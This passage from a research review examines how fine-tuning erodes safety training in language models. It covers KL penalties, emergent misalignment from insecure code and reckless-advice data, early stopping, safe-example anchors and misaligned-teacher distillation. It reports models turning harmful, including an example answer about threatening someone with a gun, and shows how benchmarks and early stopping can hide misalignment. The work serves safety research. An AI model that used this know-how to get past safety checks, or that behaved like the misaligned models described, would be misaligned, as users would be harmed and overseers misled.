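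The reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty (β = 0.005), so they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning preserves values without a reference policy. They also used a quarter to half of SFT's learning rate and fewer than half as many steps. Any of these could account for part of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. The comparison of SFT with and without a penalty is cleaner, because only the penalty changed. It covers two of the models and divides the measures more finely.

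| β in SFT | Average change (points) | Measures that shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift, even though it applied only to mathematics and programming text. It also undid some of the improvements from SFT.

Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be enough, because much of the drift appears while the model is still learning the task. In one run on mathematics, the instruction-following score fell by 11.8 points in total, with 7.4 of those points lost by the first checkpoint they evaluated. Sycophancy worsened early and then partly recovered. The model's internal activations kept moving away from the starting point during that recovery, so the behaviour improved without the model returning to its earlier state.

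Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closer to testing the methods that reference-free training relies on. They gave five models safety training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K without any penalty. They used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and one or two epochs. The score for safe behaviour fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and larger models lost less. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and doesn't train models to comply with dangerous requests, so the loss of safe behaviour was a side effect.

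Most of these settings kept the model within 0.3 nats per token, and the paper describes small learning rates, early stopping and LoRA as implicit limits on drift. These limits hold only because people usually choose settings that stay inside them. A model can also lose much of its safety training while staying within this range. Over a 200-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats, and the helpfulness score had nearly collapsed by that point.

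Their remedy is to change the safety training itself, so that its effects survive whatever fine-tuning comes later. Instead of the average reward, they maximise the lowest average reward among all policies within a given KL of the current one. For a fixed λ, which sets how cautious the training is, this amounts to maximising

−λ · ln E[exp(−r/λ)]

Suppose a refusal of a dangerous request earns 1, compliance earns 0, and λ = 0.1. Raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.99% adds only 0.01 to the average reward, but it raises this objective from 0.46 to 0.88. Training therefore continues to target rare failures that barely change the average reward. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way lost substantially less safety under later SFT and reinforcement learning. The method still uses a KL penalty during the safety training, but whoever fine-tunes the model afterwards doesn't need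 to do anything differently.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a harder test of a restraint than training on mathematics problems, because the training data push the model towards harmful behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A restraint must let the model learn the narrow task while preventing the harmful behaviour from spreading, even though the loss rewards harmful answers throughout training.

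*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each open model trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using LoRA with rank 32. A matching run used secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10. For an opening about a betrayal of trust, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

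The usual safety benchmarks can miss such a change. On eight harmless questions, the insecure GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the secure model. But on a benchmark of harmful requests, the insecure model refused 98.1% of the time, nearly as often as the secure model (99.0%).

Of the 12 open models, two became misaligned in both of their runs and three more in one run. This happened within a single epoch of low-rank training, so neither the short training nor the low-rank constraint prevented it. The two models that became misaligned in both runs, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that small models may lack the capacity for the effect. That explanation can hold only for some kinds of data, because all 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them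 on reckless medical advice.

Lowering an adapter's rank doesn't prevent this drift. Turner and colleagues designed a set-up in which a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause it, and *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues scaled the rank-one update by 256, compared with 2 in their rank-32 runs, so the update could still be large despite its low rank.

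The same experiments show how fragile such measurements can be. Rao and colleagues trained the misaligned model on safe financial advice, and about 40 examples seemed to remove the misalignment so thoroughly that a second round of training on risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. Superficial features such as length could also make a defence that adds safe examples look better or worse than it is.

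Measured misalignment also depends on the test prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on bad advice about one subject were often nearly as misaligned on other subjects. The kind of request made more difference than the subject, and misalignment was usually highest when the test asked for the same kind of response as the training data. A model has much less room to give a coherent harmful answer when summarising a passage of mathematics than when answering an open question about a risky investment. A safety check made up mostly of summaries could therefore miss a model that gives dangerous advice.

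### Stopping earlier or learning more slowly

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one where the insecure model was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. The table covers the seven code runs that ended in misalignment.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
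| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping training early enough avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The right step to stop at ranged from 8 to 36, and differed by a factor of two between runs of the same model. No stopping point chosen in advance would suit every run, so a developer would have to test for misalignment during training.

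"Not significantly worse" is also a weak standard of safety. In its other run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below its secure counterpart on the ten-point scale, but this didn't count as misalignment because the difference wasn't statistically significant. A smaller difference, 1.02 points, did count for Qwen3-235B. Some checkpoints in the table may therefore have drifted further than their label suggests.

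Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. One of the 12 models had no safe checkpoint. For the other 11, the last safe checkpoint came after an average of 39% of the total fall in training loss, and 72% at most. Progress in the coding runs was measured with a test of the task itself, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. According to the paper, reckless advice about patients is already close to what a test of harmful attitudes measures, so the model can't learn one without showing the other. Early stopping works only if the model learns the wanted behaviour before the unwanted one, and that order depends on the data.

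OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the team lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its alignment gap from the secure model shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. This is a large benefit from one untuned change, although about a quarter of the misalignment remained. The result agrees with those on small learning rates and forgetting.

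Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, not far above the 36% of the version trained on secure code and well below the 74% of the fully trained one. The results for Qwen3-235B were more worrying. Its early-stopped version had looked safe in its ordinary answers, but under prompts of this kind it was misaligned 43–48% of the time, close to the 52–53% of the fully trained version, while the version trained on secure code reached only 21–27%.

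### A KL penalty or a few safe examples

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared an explicit penalty with a defence that keeps the reference policy out of the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets. The penalty was a KL term on the same training data, with a weight of 0.1. The other defence interleaved harmless instructions and good answers with the harmful data, adding 5% to the dataset.

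They chose the safe examples either at random or by a score. To compute the score, they ran each candidate answer through the aligned model and through several models that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets:

score = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + a small constant)

A high score means that the answer is more likely under the aligned model than under the misaligned ones, so training on it counteracts misalignment in particular. Refusals also scored highly, but they were removed because they made the trained models less coherent. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. The figure in brackets is the percentage on the trained task, where the model is supposed to learn the bad behaviour.

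| Harmful data | No defence | KL penalty | Random safe examples | Selected safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 (51.6) | 0.4 (25.7) | 0.6 (51.7) | 0.3 (52.8) |
| Legal advice | 25.3 (22.7) | 2.2 (8.7) | 2.3 (21.2) | 0.8 (21.7) |
| Medical advice | 19.8 (51.7) | 1.6 (35.8) | 4.4 (52.0) | 1.5 (52.4) |
| Security advice | 26.3 (16.8) | 2.0 (6.6) | 1.4 (17.2) | 1.3 (18.2) |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by about 90% on every dataset, although it was applied only to prompts from the harmful task. It also made the model learn much less of the trained task, so part of this reduction comes from the model learning less. The selected examples reduced misalignment at least as much and barely affected learning of the task. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the defences mean little, but the penalty hindered learning of the trained task much more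 than the selected examples did on all four datasets.

A penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations had almost no effect. On legal advice, 25.3% of the general answers were misaligned without the penalty and 26.8% with it. This fits earlier evidence that raw activation distance is a poor measure of drift.

Safe examples are a kind of SFT anchor, and Kaczér and colleagues also tried anchors that the aligned model wrote itself. These reduced misalignment about as well as random examples from other sources (1.3% on legal advice and 4.9% on medical advice) and kept the answers somewhat more coherent. The source of the text mattered less here than in the Verilog experiment on forgetting, perhaps because almost any well-behaved answer goes against a general tendency to give harmful ones.

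To measure how much the defences impair learning on harmless tasks, the team redefined the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary SFT and SFT with safe examples both reached 30–38% accuracy on the redefined problems, but accuracy with the KL penalty never exceeded 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. The starting model had scored about zero on both tasks, so a developer can't tell from a low starting score whether a penalty will block learning. A likely reason for the difference is that a Faroese answer is a phrase copied from a given passage, which the model already considers probable, whereas the model has learned ordinary arithmetic and so gives the redefined answer almost no probability.

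A penalty also protects a model only during training that includes it. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after a little further training without the penalty.

Training for more epochs can overcome a constraint even while it is still being applied. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on incorrect financial advice. After one epoch, 40% of its answers to general prompts were misaligned, up from zero. They identified 20 internal features that could both induce and reverse the misalignment, and added a loss term that penalised the model whenever fine-tuning pushed one of these features past its value in a frozen copy of the starting model. Across six kinds of training data, this cut misalignment by 93% on average and reduced performance on the trained task by about 4%, a better trade-off than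 with a KL penalty.

When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong versions of the penalty. Features other than the 20 penalised ones seem to have produced the same behaviour. Replacing all the activations in the penalised layer with the starting model's removed the misalignment again, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. A defence that looks nearly complete after one epoch may therefore only have delayed the change.

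### A misaligned teacher

A KL penalty can preserve good values only if the reference policy has them, and on-policy distillation makes this easy to test. The student model generates responses, a teacher model scores each token, and the loss is the reverse KL from the teacher, with the teacher taking the place of the reference policy.

Askin and colleagues trained a teacher model on harmful answers to one kind of request. The student started as the original, aligned version of the same model, and its training used only harmless prompts. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

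| | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The student's misalignment rate was 6.7% before training, and the teacher's was 83.3%. Learning from its own samples did not protect the student from the teacher's misalignment. On varied prompts, it picked up more of that misalignment this way than by imitating the teacher's text. The team suspected that training was amplifying the harmful answers the student occasionally wrote by itself. With another model, they discarded every sample that a judge considered misaligned (15–20% of the total) before updating the weights, but the student ended up just as misaligned.

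These results limit what we can conclude from the experiments in which reinforcement learning caused so little forgetting. In those experiments, a program or a fixed rule marked the answers, and the marks carried no information about values. When another model scores every token, the scores carry a great deal of that information, even if each response looks harmless. Such scores can also restore values. On-policy distillation with an aligned teacher and ordinary prompts returned misaligned students almost to their original behaviour. A final distillation stage like GLM-5's could therefore recover lost values as well as skills, if its teachers still have them.

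### Why the smallest weight change can be the harmful one

Small learning rates, few epochs and early stopping all favour solutions close to the starting weights, but staying close may not prevent general misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs a smaller weight change to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned on the trained task alone, and that the general solution is also more stable.

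A model with two adjustable weights shows how this could happen. One unit of the general weight, g, adds 3 to the log-odds of a harmful answer on every prompt. One unit of the narrow weight, n, adds 1, but only on the trained task. Training has to raise the log-odds on that task by 6, so 3g + n must equal 6. Suppose harmful answers on other tasks start at 0.1%.

| Solution | g | n | Distance moved | Rise in log-odds on the task | Harmful answers elsewhere |
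|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6 | 18% |
| Narrow weight only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Halfway to the shortest solution | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3 | 1.5% |

The shortest solution relies mostly on the general weight, g, because each unit of it achieves more. Plain gradient descent moves straight to this solution, since the gradient for g is always three times the gradient for n. Adam would move both weights at about the same speed and end near g = n = 1.5, where three-quarters of the change still spreads to other prompts. Stopping halfway reduces the harm but also halves the learning. A limit on the distance moved can rule out the narrow solution and still allow the harmful one.

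It doesn't follow that larger steps or longer training would be safer, because the argument applies to solutions that fit the training data equally well, and a run that stops sooner also fits the data less. Some evidence also goes against the simple version of the argument. At the lower learning rate, GPT-4o kept nearly all of its new skill but lost three-quarters of its misalignment, and most of the coding runs learned their task before they became misaligned. In those cases the narrow skill must have needed less movement than the general change, or at least have come first. The medical advice runs look more like the two-weight model, since the task and the misalignment appeared together.

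The model may also explain why safe examples work so well. They add a second requirement, that harmful answers on other prompts must not become more likely, and only the narrow solution meets both requirements. That solution is three times as far from the starting weights as the harmful one, so a developer who chose the closer of the two would choose the harmful one.
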